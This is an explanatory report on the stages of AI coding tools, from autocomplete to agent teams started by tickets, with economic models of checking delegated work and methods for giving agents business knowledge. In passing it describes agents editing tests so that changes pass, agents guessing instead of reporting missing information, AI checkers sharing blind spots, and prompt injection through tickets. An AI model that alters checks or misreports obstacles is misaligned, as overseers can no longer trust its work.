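# From prompted coding help to agent teams that start work from tickets: the stages, the evidence and the risks

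## The three stages and what changes between them

AI coding tools use a large language model, a system that learns from text and code and generates more of both, to write or change software. GitHub Copilot, the first that developers adopted widely, appeared in June 2022 and suggested code as its user typed. From early 2025, vendors added agents that edit several files and run commands on their own (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*). OpenAI writes in a guide for engineering teams that developers spend less time generating code with an agent inside the editor and more time "delegating entire workflows". By 2026, an agent could also start from a schedule or an event in another system, without anyone typing a request. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (Bui and Evangelopoulos, 2026) names Cursor Automations, Claude Code Routines and Jules Scheduled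 Tasks as examples.

This history suggests three stages. In prompted assistance, a person writes the code with an AI tool that completes lines or answers requests, and accepts or refuses every suggestion. With a delegated agent, a person hands over a whole task, and the agent edits files, runs tests and returns a finished change. In a ticket-triggered agent team, several agents start work when someone creates a ticket or changes its state, without a person starting each run. A result about one stage is weak evidence about another, so the boundaries need careful definition.

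### The working parts

A program's source files are its codebase. A team keeps them in a repository, where a version-control system, usually Git, records every change. A developer saves a set of related changes as a commit, with a short description, and the team can later reverse it.

Most work begins with a ticket, which many developers call an issue. It is a unit of work recorded in an issue tracker such as Jira, Linear or GitHub Issues. The ticket describes what someone wants, contains the discussion about it and has a status such as "to do" or "in progress". Whoever takes the ticket creates a branch, a separate line of the codebase where changes don't affect anyone else's work. When the work is finished, they submit a pull request, which proposes the change for review. A person or a program can review the change before it enters the main codebase.

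Automated tests are part of that check. A test is a short program that runs a piece of the code on a known input and compares the result with the right answer. Many teams have a server that runs all the tests on each proposed change, a practice called continuous integration. If the tests pass and the reviewer approves, someone merges the change into the main branch. Merged code reaches users with the next release, a package with a version number and a list of changes.

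An AI agent here is a language model that uses tools in a loop. The program around the model sends it text containing the task, some source files and any standing instructions. The model responds with a request to use a tool, for example to search the files, edit one of them or run the tests. The program carries out the request, appends the result to the text and calls the model again. If a test has failed, the text now includes the error message, and the model can request another edit. Lulla, Nersesyan and colleagues call this cycle the agent loop in *Loop Engineering* (2026). It runs until the model gives its final answer, the goal is reached or time runs out.

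That text does not include company rules that nobody wrote down or that are in documents the agent cannot open. Domain context means the rules, conventions, architecture and past decisions of a particular business and codebase that a request leaves out.

### Four questions that separate the stages

Bui and Evangelopoulos, who work at Google Labs, distinguish autonomy from proactivity, which people often confuse. Autonomy means that an agent can act without supervision, and proactivity means that it decides whether and when to act without an explicit prompt. An agent that works alone for three hours after a developer's request has a good deal of autonomy but no proactivity. The event or scan that starts a run is called its trigger. In the first two stages, the trigger is always a person's request.

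A developer who writes the code herself already knows most of the domain context and fills gaps without noticing, but an agent that works alone needs that context in a form it can read. In *From Autocomplete to Autopilot*, an account of one engineer's practice at GoDaddy, Han found that agents can use only what is in the repository, so knowledge "in people's heads" has to move into files.

The remaining questions are how much the agent does before a person checks its work, and what it may access or change. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) covers both in its six levels, which are defined by what the agent does, what a person still approves and how far the agent's actions reach. At the lowest level, the tool suggests text, and a mistake can affect the line the developer is working on. The security risks change at level 3, where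 the agent begins to run commands and a flaw can damage the developer's machine or a build server. They change again at level 4, where the person approves a finished result instead of each step, and a flaw can reach shared systems before anyone has checked it.

| | Prompted assistance | Delegated agent | Ticket-triggered agent team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the work? | A developer, by typing or asking | A person who hands over one particular task | A standing rule that responds to a new or changed ticket |
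| Where does the domain context come from? | Mostly the developer, plus the open files | The task description, the repository and its instruction files | The ticket, the repository and connected records, with no person at hand when the run starts |
| How much happens before a person looks? | A line or a fragment of code | A finished change, usually a pull request | Anything from a plan to a pull request that other agents have already checked |
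| What may the agent touch? | Only text that the developer accepts | A working copy of the codebase, a command line, the tests and whatever services the person connects | The same, plus the issue tracker and any shared system that the team's policy opens |

Starting work from tickets also lets more people influence an agent, because anyone with permission to file a ticket can write text that the agent will read. That text could contain a prompt injection, which is text placed where an agent will read it and worded to pass for an instruction.

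### One ticket at each stage

Suppose a customer buys goods for 200 with a discount of 20, and sales tax is 20 per cent. The company's rule is to subtract the discount before adding tax, which gives 216. Its billing code adds tax to the full 200 before subtracting the discount, which gives 220. The customer complains, and a support worker writes in a ticket that the invoice total is wrong when a discount applies, but does not mention the tax rule.

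In prompted assistance, a developer picks up the ticket, opens the billing code and finds the function that adds up the invoice. She knows the tax rule from a meeting she once attended about it. As she starts to reorder the calculation, the tool proposes the next two lines. She accepts one and rewrites the other. She asks the tool for a test, corrects the expected total to 216, runs everything and opens a pull request for a colleague to read.

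With a delegated agent, the same developer assigns the ticket to the agent and works on something else. The agent searches the repository, finds the function and reads in an instruction file that tax is applied after discounts. It swaps the two steps, adds a test and runs the whole suite. An old test fails because its author had copied the wrong total into it, so the agent changes that test. The developer comes back to a pull request with three edited files. She has to judge whether the change to the old test was legitimate without having seen the run that led to it.

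With a ticket-triggered agent team, no developer chooses this ticket. Instead, it is detected by an orchestrator, such as Symphony, which is a program that selects which tickets get an agent and starts, restarts and stops the runs. One agent reproduces the wrong total, another writes the fix, and a third compares the fix with the ticket. A developer first learns of the problem when she is asked to review the pull request. If the tax rule is missing from the files, the agent that writes the fix has no basis for choosing 216 over 220. The agent that checks the fix has no basis either, because both work from the same ticket.

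### Published staging schemes

Practitioners and researchers have drawn up many such ladders, and their levels measure different things. In January 2026 Dan Shapiro published six levels, numbered 0 to 5, modelled on the driving-automation levels that the US road-safety agency created in 2013. In *The Five Levels*, he bases them on having seen "dozens of companies" struggle to put AI to work on code, each moving through the same tiers. Willison (2026) summarises them in a note also titled *The Five Levels*. Level 0 is "spicy autocomplete", the original Copilot or snippets that a developer pastes from ChatGPT. At level 1 the model writes unimportant pieces under full human review, and at level 2 it works as a pair programmer, but a person still reads every line. At level 3 AI generates most of the code and the developer becomes a full-time reviewer. At level 4 the developer becomes something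 like an engineering manager, who works on specifications and plans. As Phoenix paraphrases it in *The Five Levels Are Gated by Verification, Not Intelligence*, you write the specification, leave for twelve hours and check whether the tests pass.

Level 5 is the "dark software factory", named after robot factories that run with the lights off. Willison talked to a team that works this way, later identified as StrongDM's AI team. Its members never look at the code the agents produce. They spend their effort on tests, simulations of related systems and demonstrations that the software works.

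Shapiro's scale is based on the human role, above all how closely a person inspects the code. Levels 0 to 2 correspond roughly to prompted assistance, and levels 3 and 4 to a delegated agent. Who starts the work does not affect the level. A company could reach level 5 without connecting an agent to its issue tracker, since people may still write and submit each specification. A company that starts agents on every ticket and has developers read every line of the resulting code would be at about level 3.

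Salesforce Engineering's scheme does include the trigger. In *The Agent Coding Maturity Curve*, Pack describes nine stages. The first five describe what developers learn more than changes in how they delegate. Developers get excited, write code for every chore, accumulate their own instructions for agents, discover that the results are unreliable, and settle on shared, tested tools. Teams of agents first appear at stage 6. Pack reports running up to twenty agents on forty new features, with a separate agent to validate the work and another to combine it. Stage 7 adds a control room for several such teams.

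Events first start the work at Pack's stage 8. A ticket reporting a bug, or a failing test, prompts an agent to gather context and draft a plan, which a person must approve before any code is written. At stage 9, the agents also write the patch, run the checks and package the evidence before anyone reviews the work. Atlassian, which makes Jira, describes an arrangement closer to stage 9, in which developers control merging but the steps before it run without them.

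Demirer and colleagues classify tools rather than teams. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. A synchronous agent works alongside a developer who watches, reviews and approves. An asynchronous agent works on a task independently and returns a result. In their chain from code to release, autocomplete helps only with writing code, a synchronous agent generates code and files, and an asynchronous agent also produces commits and pull requests. None of the categories requires an automatic trigger. With GitHub's agent, released in May 2025, a developer assigns an issue as she would to a colleague. The agent then edits the code on a cloud machine, runs tests and puts its work in a draft pull request. Asynchronous agents, as the study describes them, are therefore delegated agents, so its results for them belong with the data from working developers and do not cover ticket-triggered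 teams.

The same level number can mean different things on different scales. *Agentic Software Engineering* (2025), an academic scheme that also borrows the driving levels, puts GitHub Copilot at level 2, as a tool that turns a description of a function into a complete block of code. Shapiro puts the original Copilot at level 0. A claim that a company is "at level 2" therefore means little unless the reader knows which scale it uses.

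These schemes also rest on little measurement. Pack relies on his own learning, conversations with nearly one hundred developers, and feedback and usage data that he does not present, and he allows that the order may vary. Shapiro generalises from companies he has seen. Bui and Evangelopoulos compare products using public documentation and present no measured results. The schemes are not all independent either, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than their number would suggest. Lulla and colleagues note that the practitioner Addy Osmani built his by revising eight stages that Steve Yegge had published in January 2026. Demirer and colleagues use data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers to estimate how output changes after a developer adopts each kind of tool. None of this work tests whether teams must go through the stages in order, or whether they benefit from advancing.

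### Borderline cases

Synchronous agents can count as either prompted assistance or delegated agents, depending on how they are used. Demirer and colleagues concede that the boundary between synchronous and asynchronous use is increasingly blurred, because Codex and Claude Code can work in either mode. Jha and colleagues likewise base their levels on how people use an agent, not on the product. The sensible test is what the developer judges. A developer who approves or refuses each edit as it appears is using prompted assistance. She has delegated the work if she hands over the whole invoice bug and judges the finished change, even if she watched the agent work.

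Assigning a ticket to an agent is harder to place in a stage, because the assignment is itself an event in the issue tracker. Bui and Evangelopoulos put the GitHub Copilot coding agent in their "scheduled" level, for agents that run on a schedule or a predefined event, while Demirer and colleagues describe a developer handing it a task. In this report, a person who assigns a ticket to an agent is still at stage two, because she has decided that this particular ticket should go to an agent now. At stage three, a rule that someone wrote earlier determines which tickets go to an agent and when, and the person who files the ticket may not know that any agent exists. When Lulla and colleagues searched public repositories for agents that run by themselves, they similarly counted a run that a person starts with a mention or a label as interactive use.

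How a run starts and how many agents take part are separate dimensions, and a company can change one without changing the other. A single agent that starts when a ticket appears has the trigger of stage three but no team. The opposite case, in which a person starts several agents, is also common. Han describes starting three sessions over breakfast, each on a different task, and having three pull requests ready by the morning meeting. Pack's twenty agents likewise worked from a plan in a session that he ran himself. Lulla and colleagues report that Osmani draws a related distinction between agency, which is how far one agent proceeds without a person, and orchestration, which is how many agents run at once and who coordinates them.

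"Team" can mean two arrangements. Several agents may divide one ticket by role, as in the invoice example, or each agent may take its own ticket while an orchestrator keeps track. One agent checks another's work only in the first arrangement, which may be more than a small bug needs. Pack remarks that work too small to occupy an agent team for a meaningful time is probably just a task. The invoice error looks like such a task, and a company with a good orchestrator might well give it to one agent.

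Agents that start on a trigger but don't work in teams may well be the more common half of stage three at present. Lulla and colleagues confirmed agents that start by schedule or event in 217 of 36,487 public repositories, and most of those runs reviewed existing pull requests rather than writing code from tickets. The count leaves out private company code and any schedules that developers keep on their own machines.

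### Different stages for different work

A stage describes how a team handles a kind of work, and the same team can be at all three in one week. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) writes this as AutonomyLevel = f(Task, Context, CollaborationPattern), meaning that the level depends on the task, its setting and the way people and agents share the work. *From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering* (2026), which draws on public and technical writing, similarly suggests that routine changes with a clear specification may suit more automation, while novel designs, ambiguous requirements and safety-critical systems need closer supervision. Once the tax rules are in writing, the billing team might let tickets about wrong totals start agents, but still design the invoices for a new country by hand with an assistant in the editor.

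The codebase matters as much as the task. Phoenix reports working at Shapiro's level 4 on his own projects, where strict automatic checks catch most errors and he can leave agents running overnight. In a client's old codebase, with unreliable tests and rules that only one person knows, he drops to level 2 in the same week and with the same model. This is one developer's account, but it is plausible that an agent can work unattended only as long as something other than a person can detect its mistakes.

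Teams can also move back to an earlier stage. *Soei* (2026) proposes making this automatic. An agent would earn a level of autonomy for one class of task by meeting a standard on a fixed set of trials, and would lose it if later results worsened, for instance after a change of model. This report has no evidence of the design in use. Some projects have already moved back manually. In 12 of the 217 repositories where Lulla and colleagues confirmed self-starting agents, someone had switched off every trigger the researchers could find.

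## Economic theory: why firms delegate longer stretches of work, and what limits the gain

The staging schemes describe an order of progress but do not explain why a firm would follow it. One economic explanation is that the firm pays for a developer's time whenever she stops to check an AI tool's work, so it has a reason to let the tool do more between checks. But a longer unchecked stretch is more likely to contain a mistake, and people still have to decide what to build and what to release.

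The models below cover how much work an agent does before a person checks it. None includes a ticket or a trigger, so they explain the move from prompted assistance to a delegated agent better than the move to a team of agents that starts work from tickets.

### Checking once instead of three times

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) treats production as a fixed sequence of steps, all of which are needed for any output. A firm can handle each step in one of three ways. A person does a manual step without AI. In an augmented step, a person tells an AI tool what to do and then checks the output. In an automated step, the AI's output goes straight to the next AI step, and nobody checks it. Automated steps exist only inside a chain, a run of consecutive AI steps where a person checks only the output of the last one.

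Let t be the time a person spends on one attempt at a step, which covers both prompting the AI and checking what it returns. Let q be the probability that the attempt succeeds. If it fails, the person tries again, so an augmented step takes t/q on average. For a chain of n steps, the average is:

expected time = t_last / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

Here t_last is the time for the last step alone. It stays the same however long the chain is, because there is only one check. The product of the probabilities shrinks with every added step, because a failure at any step makes the whole attempt fail.

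Suppose the invoice ticket has three steps: find the cause, change the calculation and write a test. Each step takes 30 minutes by hand, or 10 minutes to prompt the AI and check its work, and failed attempts are repeated until they succeed. If the AI succeeds at each step 90 per cent of the time, a separately checked step takes about 11 minutes on average, and all three take 33. Delegating the three steps together, with one 10-minute prompt and check, succeeds 73 per cent of the time and takes an average of 10/0.729, or about 14 minutes. If the AI succeeds at each step only half the time, checking the steps separately takes 60 minutes on average, while delegating them together succeeds once in eight attempts and takes 80.

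| AI success at each step | All by hand | Three separate checks | Check after steps 2 and 3 | One check at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90 min | 100 min | 144 min | 370 min |
| 50% | 90 min | 60 min | 60 min | 80 min |
| 60% | 90 min | 50 min | 44 min | 46 min |
| 70% | 90 min | 43 min | 35 min | 29 min |
| 90% | 90 min | 33 min | 23 min | 14 min |

The firm's cheapest choice depends on the AI's success rate. Below 33 per cent, it would do everything by hand. Between 33 and 50 per cent, it would check every step. Between 50 and about 62 per cent, it would check twice, after the second step and again after the third. Above that, it would run the steps as a single chain and check once. The single chain becomes cheaper than three separate checks at about 58 per cent, but checking twice is cheaper than either until about 62 per cent.

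### Why a small improvement can change the whole arrangement

As the AI becomes more reliable, the time required by the best arrangement falls gradually, but the arrangement changes abruptly. The invoice team should check twice at 61 per cent reliability and once at 63 per cent. Demirer and colleagues call a point where the best arrangement changes a "reorganization threshold". Between thresholds, each further gain in reliability saves less time than the one before, but at a threshold the saving from each gain jumps. In the invoice example, an extra percentage point saves about 1.1 minutes just below the last threshold and about 2.1 minutes just above it.

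A team might therefore gain little from several model upgrades and then reorganise its work after the next one. This may explain why a team would suddenly move from approving single edits to receiving finished pull requests. In the economic model, though, the firm already knows every success rate. A real team has to discover these rates, so it may reorganise too early or too late.

A chain can even include a step that a person does faster. In an example from Demirer and colleagues, the middle step of three takes 6 units of time by hand. AI succeeds on only 30 per cent of attempts, and each attempt takes 3.5 units to prompt and check, so using AI for that step alone would take about 11.7 units on average. The first step takes 25 units by hand and 25 per AI attempt, with 95 per cent reliability. The last step takes 8 units by hand and 4 per AI attempt, with 90 per cent reliability.

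If the firm picks the cheaper method for each step separately, a person does the first two, AI does the third, and the total cost is 35.4. One chain over all three steps costs 15.6. Each attempt requires only the 4-unit check of the last step, and the chain succeeds about one time in four, so a person makes that check about four times on average. The saving depends on whether a quick look at the final output can reveal a mistake in the middle step.

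The order of the steps also matters. In another of their four-step examples, two steps cost 8 units each by hand, and AI does them with 70 per cent reliability at 6 units per attempt. The other two cost 6 units each by hand, and AI usually fails at them. If the two kinds alternate, using AI saves nothing, so the firm does everything by hand for 28 units. If the two 8-unit steps are next to each other, AI can do both in one chain, and the total falls to about 24.

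A developer breaks a chain in the same way when she has to stop halfway through a ticket to ask the accounts department about the tax rule. Writing the rule down could save more than the minutes she spends asking, because the work before and after the question could then be done in one stretch.

Over a longer period, the firm can also redraw people's jobs. In the model, the wage bill for a job is the skill it requires multiplied by the time it takes, including time spent handing work to the next person. With narrow jobs, the firm avoids paying a highly skilled person for simple work but needs more hand-offs. If checking work takes less skill and time than doing it, AI makes broad jobs cheaper. It also makes hand-offs cheaper, which favours narrow jobs. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the net effect is an empirical question, so their model does not predict whether agents will turn specialist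 developers into generalists.

### When one check is not enough

The chain in the invoice example saves time because the final check takes 10 minutes whether the AI has done one step or three. Demirer and colleagues illustrate this with a data scientist who needs the same effort to check a report whether the AI only drafted it or also ran the analysis. This is doubtful for code, because someone who reviews the finished invoice change has to judge the diagnosis, the new calculation and the test.

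If one person takes 30 minutes to check everything, the chain takes 30/0.729, or 41 minutes, compared with 33 minutes for separate checks. At 90 per cent reliability, the chain is faster only if one person can check everything in less than about 24 minutes. The result therefore depends heavily on how long developers actually spend on review, and the data from working developers and firms are relevant to that.

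Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that checking time may grow with the length of a chain. They argue that chaining still saves time if the extra checking for a step takes less time than the step would take on its own. The invoice example shows that this condition is not quite enough. Each step adds ten minutes of checking, less than the 11 minutes a separately checked step takes, but the chain still takes longer overall because a failure in any step means repeating the whole check.

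In the model, every check also finds every failure. In practice, a reviewer who does not know the tax rule could approve a total of 220, and the invoice would be wrong despite the time saved. The model also gives each new attempt the same chance of success as the last. That is reasonable when the AI fails by chance, but if the tax rule is missing from the files, the AI still lacks it on the tenth attempt. Tests that run inside the chain can help with both problems if they contain the right rule. An agent can then correct some mistakes before anyone spends time on them, which raises q in the model.

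The formula also gives a rough estimate of what an automatic trigger could add. Suppose that 2 of the 10 minutes are spent on prompting and a ticket replaces the prompt completely. At 90 per cent reliability, the chain then takes 11 minutes instead of 14. This saves about 3 minutes, compared with the 20 saved by replacing three checks with one. But the model includes only working time, not waiting time, so the estimate excludes the benefit of starting a ticket that would otherwise sit untouched for a week.

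The evidence for chaining is still indirect. Demirer and colleagues combined a US database of occupations with records of the tasks people give to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. The database does not list tasks in order, so they used a language model to arrange them. Tasks done with AI appeared next to each other more often than in random orderings, but the average run was only 1.45 tasks long. After controlling for differences between occupations or kinds of task, the researchers found that a task was 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to be done with AI if an adjacent task was too.

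They also studied business processes for which practitioners had recorded the order of the steps. Firms used AI for a smaller share of the work when the steps that suited AI were scattered. The occupation data did not clearly show this pattern. All of these findings are associations across many kinds of work, so they do not establish that savings on checking caused the pattern or that it holds for software teams.

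### Why more code does not bring as many more releases

A large saving in one part of the work can be a modest saving overall. Suppose the invoice fix also needs 90 minutes of other human work, such as agreeing the rule with accounts and preparing the release. Cutting the coding from 90 minutes to 14 makes it more than six times faster, but the total falls only from 180 minutes to 104, so the whole job is less than twice as fast.

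In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer and colleagues model software production as six layers: lines of code, files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases. At each layer above the first, a team combines the output of the layer below with further effort, such as review, coordination and design decisions. The result depends on how easily these two inputs can replace each other, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above 1, plentiful code can largely make up for scarce review. When it is below 1, the two are complements, and more code adds little without more review. At zero, the team needs them in fixed proportions.

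Suppose that AI multiplies the output of one layer by A. If nothing else changes, the output of the next layer is multiplied by:

[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The share θ measures how strongly a layer depends on the one below it. If θ is 0.5, a 1 per cent increase in the lower layer's output raises the upper layer's output by about 0.5 per cent.

The researchers estimate from developer data that σ is 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. For illustration, θ is set here at 0.5. If code output doubles, A^ρ is 1/8, and the next layer's output is multiplied by 0.5625^(−1/3), or 1.21, a rise of 21 per cent. If the supply of code were unlimited, the first term would disappear and the multiplier would be 0.5^(−1/3), or 1.26, so the next layer's output would rise by only 26 per cent.

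The gain shrinks again at every later layer. With the same values throughout, doubling the code raises output by 21 per cent one layer up, 9 per cent two layers up, 4 per cent three up and 2 per cent four up. In the model, most of the loss occurs at the first layer above the improvement whenever code and human effort are complements.

A tool's effect on releases therefore depends on the layer at which it enters as well as how good it is. Autocomplete speeds up the writing of code, so its benefit has to pass through five further layers before release, compared with two for an agent that produces pull requests. In the illustration, doubling the output of pull requests would raise the output of projects, the next layer, by 21 per cent, while doubling the lines of code, four layers below projects, would raise it by only 2 per cent. Under this model, firms have a reason to prefer an agent that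 returns a finished change over a tool that only speeds up typing. In Demirer and colleagues' account, however, neither kind of tool helps at the last two layers, where people assemble projects and release them.

Demirer and colleagues hold human effort at the later layers fixed in all these figures because the full problem has no neat solution, but they accept that developers would in practice shift their effort. If the team doubles its code and also increases its effort at the next layer by half, that layer's output rises by 68 per cent, compared with 21 per cent from the extra code alone and 16 per cent from the extra effort alone. A firm that moves the time saved on coding into review could therefore gain far more than in the basic illustration.

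In the model, work that an agent generates at a layer counts only up to the amount people have time to review. Suppose a developer can review four pull requests an hour for three hours a day. If agents produce 40 a day, 12 count and the other 28 add nothing. A ticket-triggered agent team could easily exceed this limit, because new tickets keep starting runs whether or not a reviewer is free.

The bottleneck would loosen if tests or other programs could review changes as reliably as people do, or if more code could substitute for human effort. With an elasticity of substitution of 2 and the same share, doubling the code would raise the next layer by 46 per cent, and that layer could keep growing without an upper limit as code increased. A firm could also clear the queue by merging code that nobody has read. The model does not consider that option because it gives unreviewed AI output no value,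 but real code can run and earn money without review.

### Why a worker might stop checking

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, let the worker decide how carefully to check. She chooses what share of her tasks to give to AI and how much effort to put into checking the results. More effort finds more errors, with diminishing returns, and if she finds one she redoes the task by hand. If she delegates everything, her chance of success is:

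p_AI + (1 − p_AI) × φ × p_worker

Here p_AI is the AI's success rate, p_worker is the worker's success rate on her own, and φ is the share of AI errors she finds. The worker weighs her own benefit from success against her own effort. Her employer has more at stake in each outcome and bears only part of the burden of her effort.

The worker's best choice is then one of three: doing the work by hand, delegating it with checks, or delegating it without them. Because the benefit of delegating is proportional to the share of tasks delegated, a worker who gains from delegating some tasks gains most from delegating all of them. A small difference in ability can therefore change the worker's behaviour completely.

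The default values that Huang and colleagues use show how abrupt the change can be. The worker succeeds 75 per cent of the time by hand and the AI 65 per cent. Success is worth 14 units more to the worker than failure, so delegating without checks loses her an average of 1.4 units (10 per cent of 14). If she is very poor at finding AI errors, checking isn't worth her while. She then does everything herself if a task takes 1.3 units of effort by hand, but delegates everything unchecked if it takes 1.5, which lowers her success rate from 75 to 65 per cent.

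She is 0.1 units better off. Success is worth 26 units to her employer, which loses 2.6 from the extra failures and recovers only 0.45 from her lower effort. But a worker with the same costs who is good at checking, with an ability of 1 on the paper's measure, would do best to delegate everything and check hard enough to find 60 per cent of the AI's errors. Her success rate would rise to 81 per cent, and her employer would gain as well.

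A better AI can lower the success rate of someone who is poor at checking its work. Suppose that working by hand takes her 1 unit of effort and succeeds 75 per cent of the time. When the AI succeeds 65 per cent of the time, she works by hand. If the AI improves to 70 per cent, the success she loses by delegating without checking is worth only 0.7 units to her, less than the effort she saves, so she delegates and her success rate falls to 70 per cent. Her choice is sensible for her and based on accurate information, so better information about the AI would not change it.

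This result holds only if the AI is less reliable than the worker. If it were more reliable, unchecked delegation would raise the success rate. The result also holds only if the worker loses less from a failure than her employer does and is free to decide how much to check.

In an extension, Huang and colleagues show that the switch becomes gradual if each additional delegated task is harder to fit into a worker's work than the last, although some workers still delegate too much. They also find that rewarding visible checking makes unchecked delegation less common. Software teams can only partly do this, because a repository records who approved a pull request but not whether the reviewer read the code carefully.

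Huang and colleagues use medical diagnosis data to show how a firm might estimate the model's quantities. One clinician in the data matched the experts in 45 per cent of cases when working alone and 40 per cent when using AI, but took about a third less time with AI. They present this as an illustration, not a test of the theory, and the data include no software developers.

### Why a firm might accept unchecked work

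A firm may have its own reasons to leave work unchecked. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, whose title refers to artificial general intelligence, compare the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. The cost of automating falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. They write the cost of verifying as:

cost to verify = wage × feedback time / experience

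Feedback time is how long it takes to learn the true outcome of a piece of work or a decision. It is milliseconds for code that does not compile and years for a venture capital investment. Experienced people can judge the outcome sooner, but they also earn more. If wages rise faster with experience than speed does, hiring more experienced people makes verification more expensive.

In the model, a firm automates a task when doing so costs less than the wage. It can afford to verify the result when verification costs less than a fixed budget. Tasks that meet the first condition but not the second fall into what Catalini and colleagues call the runaway risk zone. Suppose automation is cheaper than the wage for 40 per cent of all tasks, and the firm can afford to verify half of any group of tasks. Unchecked work then makes up 20 per cent of all tasks. If computing power doubles and automation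 becomes cheaper than the wage for 80 per cent of tasks, unchecked work rises to 40 per cent, even though the cost of checking has not changed.

Catalini and colleagues argue that a firm can rationally choose to deploy that work because it bears only part of the damage. Suppose checking a billing change costs 50 and prevents expected losses of 30 for the firm and 100 for its customers. The firm saves 20 by skipping the check, but the firm and its customers together lose 80. If the firm were liable for the full 130, it would pay for the check.

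In the model, checking agents' work also becomes harder and more costly over time. People acquire judgement by doing routine work, so a firm that gives this work to agents trains fewer people who could later check them, unless it pays for practice that produces no immediate output.

Firms can use AI to check an agent's work, but Catalini and colleagues warn that a checker with the same design and training may share the agent's blind spots. Suppose an agent gets 10 per cent of changes wrong. A checker that makes independent mistakes and misses a fifth of the errors would let through errors in 2 per cent of changes. A checker that misses exactly the errors the agent makes would let through all 10 per cent, and its approvals would look just as reassuring. As the invoice ticket showed, two agents that both lack the tax rule would miss the same error. Catalini and colleagues assume a large penalty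 for AI checking, but how far the errors overlap in practice has to be measured.

The central result also depends a good deal on how the costs are set up. More computing power lowers the cost of automation without limit, while the main formula for verification doesn't include computing power, so the model nearly assumes a widening gap between the two. Software is a difficult case for that assumption because tests already give fast, cheap feedback on many kinds of mistake. Catalini and colleagues classify a check that becomes measurable, such as a test, as part of execution, so their bottleneck is what no test covers, such as whether the change was the right one and whether it will cause trouble much later.

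That remainder can shrink. In the model, stronger liability leads a firm to spend more on checking, training adds to the stock of experience, and better monitoring shortens the wait for feedback. For example, if the billing team compared each day's invoices with totals the accounts department had calculated separately, it would find a wrong calculation the next morning, without waiting for a customer to complain.

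## How an agent is given knowledge of the business and the codebase

Accounts staff can catch a wrong invoice total because they know the company's tax rule. An agent assigned to change the invoicing code needs to know that rule before it writes the change, but the request often leaves the rule out.

### Why the request is not enough

Suppose the billing code has a single test for discounts, which checks that a sale of 200 comes to 216 after a 10 per cent discount and 20 per cent tax. Both steps are multiplications, so the answer is 216 whichever comes first. With the fixed discount in the customer's complaint, adding tax first gives 220 instead of 216. If an agent wrote code that added tax first, the code would pass the test but overcharge every customer who has a fixed discount.

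*The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) tested how missing information affects a model's coding work. The researchers invented four programming libraries and asked models to update code from each library's old version to its new one. Each task had 12 requirements that a program could check. In 154 trials, the models received the request but no files or tools, and they met none of the requirements. When the prompt included the change log and source files, the models met at least nine requirements in 299 of 300 trials and all 12 in 213.

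The zero is unsurprising because nobody can guess invented names, so a second experiment is more informative. Its tasks depended on eight values, each recorded in only one file and needed for four tests. For every value the researchers removed, the typical run failed exactly four more tests. Some agents used over twelve times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as others, but they all lost about the same share of tests, because searching longer cannot find a rule that isn't written down.

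Agents often guess missing information instead of asking for it. When Mohammadi and colleagues removed all eight values, agents reported being blocked in only 17 of 46 runs. Claude Opus reported this in all eight of its runs, and GPT-5 in none of its eight. If an agent guesses wrong, the developer who delegated the task has to notice the error in the finished change.

### Instruction files

The most common way to give an agent knowledge of the business and the codebase is an instruction file, a text file in the repository that the agent's software adds to every session. Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md, and Codex and many other tools read AGENTS.md. WORKFLOW.md has a related role in runs started by tickets.

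Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, checked 22,854 popular, active GitHub repositories and found the instruction files AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md or both in 26.3 per cent. The median set of instructions had 818 words. On average, about half the statements were rules, 30 per cent described the project, and the rest pointed to commands or other documents. Chatlatanagulchai, Li and Kashiwa (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, studied 2,303 such files. Of the topics they highlight, test procedures were the most common, at 75.9 per cent, followed by implementation details and architecture. Few files contained safeguards for security or performance. Both studies cover public projects, which may have fewer business rules to record than a company's billing system.

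An instruction file can state a rule without giving enough information to apply it. Zarzycki found that 74 per cent of directives gave no reason. "Apply tax after discounts" is enough for an agent working on the invoice ticket, but an agent working on refunds would have to guess whether the rule covers them too.

### Specifications, search and connected records

A specification describes what one change should do, and a plan lists the steps. Both are good places to put knowledge that matters for only one task, such as which past invoices the company has agreed to correct. But if an agent drafts the plan from a ticket that omits a tax rule, the plan will probably omit it too, so someone who knows the rule has to read the plan before the agent starts coding.

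Search lets an agent fetch code and documents when it needs them, so nobody has to predict what each task requires. But if the agent leaves a file out when it first selects candidates, that file is unavailable to every later step (Jarmak, 2026, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*). Agents may also never open a document that would help. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) reports that agents without a reminder opened a project's policy file in only 12 of 347 runs.

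An agent can also query an issue tracker or wiki directly, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools. This gives it access to past tickets and decisions that nobody copied into the repository. However, GitLab's *AI-Assisted Development Playbook* warns that the description of one MCP tool can take up about 30,000 tokens, even before the agent uses the tool. A wiki may also contain two versions of the tax rule, with nothing to show which one is in force.

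### Tests and other automatic checks

A team can also write the rule as a test, such as one that applies a fixed discount of 20 and fails if the total is 220. For rules about how code should look, teams use linters, which are programs that scan the source for forbidden patterns.

Automatic checks seem to enforce rules better than written instructions. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* cites a tool called ContextCov, which converts the rules in AGENTS.md into checks that run outside the model. Compliance was 88.3 per cent with the checks and 67.0 per cent when the same rules were only in the prompt.

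A check can cover only what its author can express as a program, though, and it offers little protection if the agent is allowed to edit it. In the invoice example, the agent changed an old test that contained the wrong total, but an agent with the wrong rule could just as easily change a correct test.

### Stale, contradictory and excessive context

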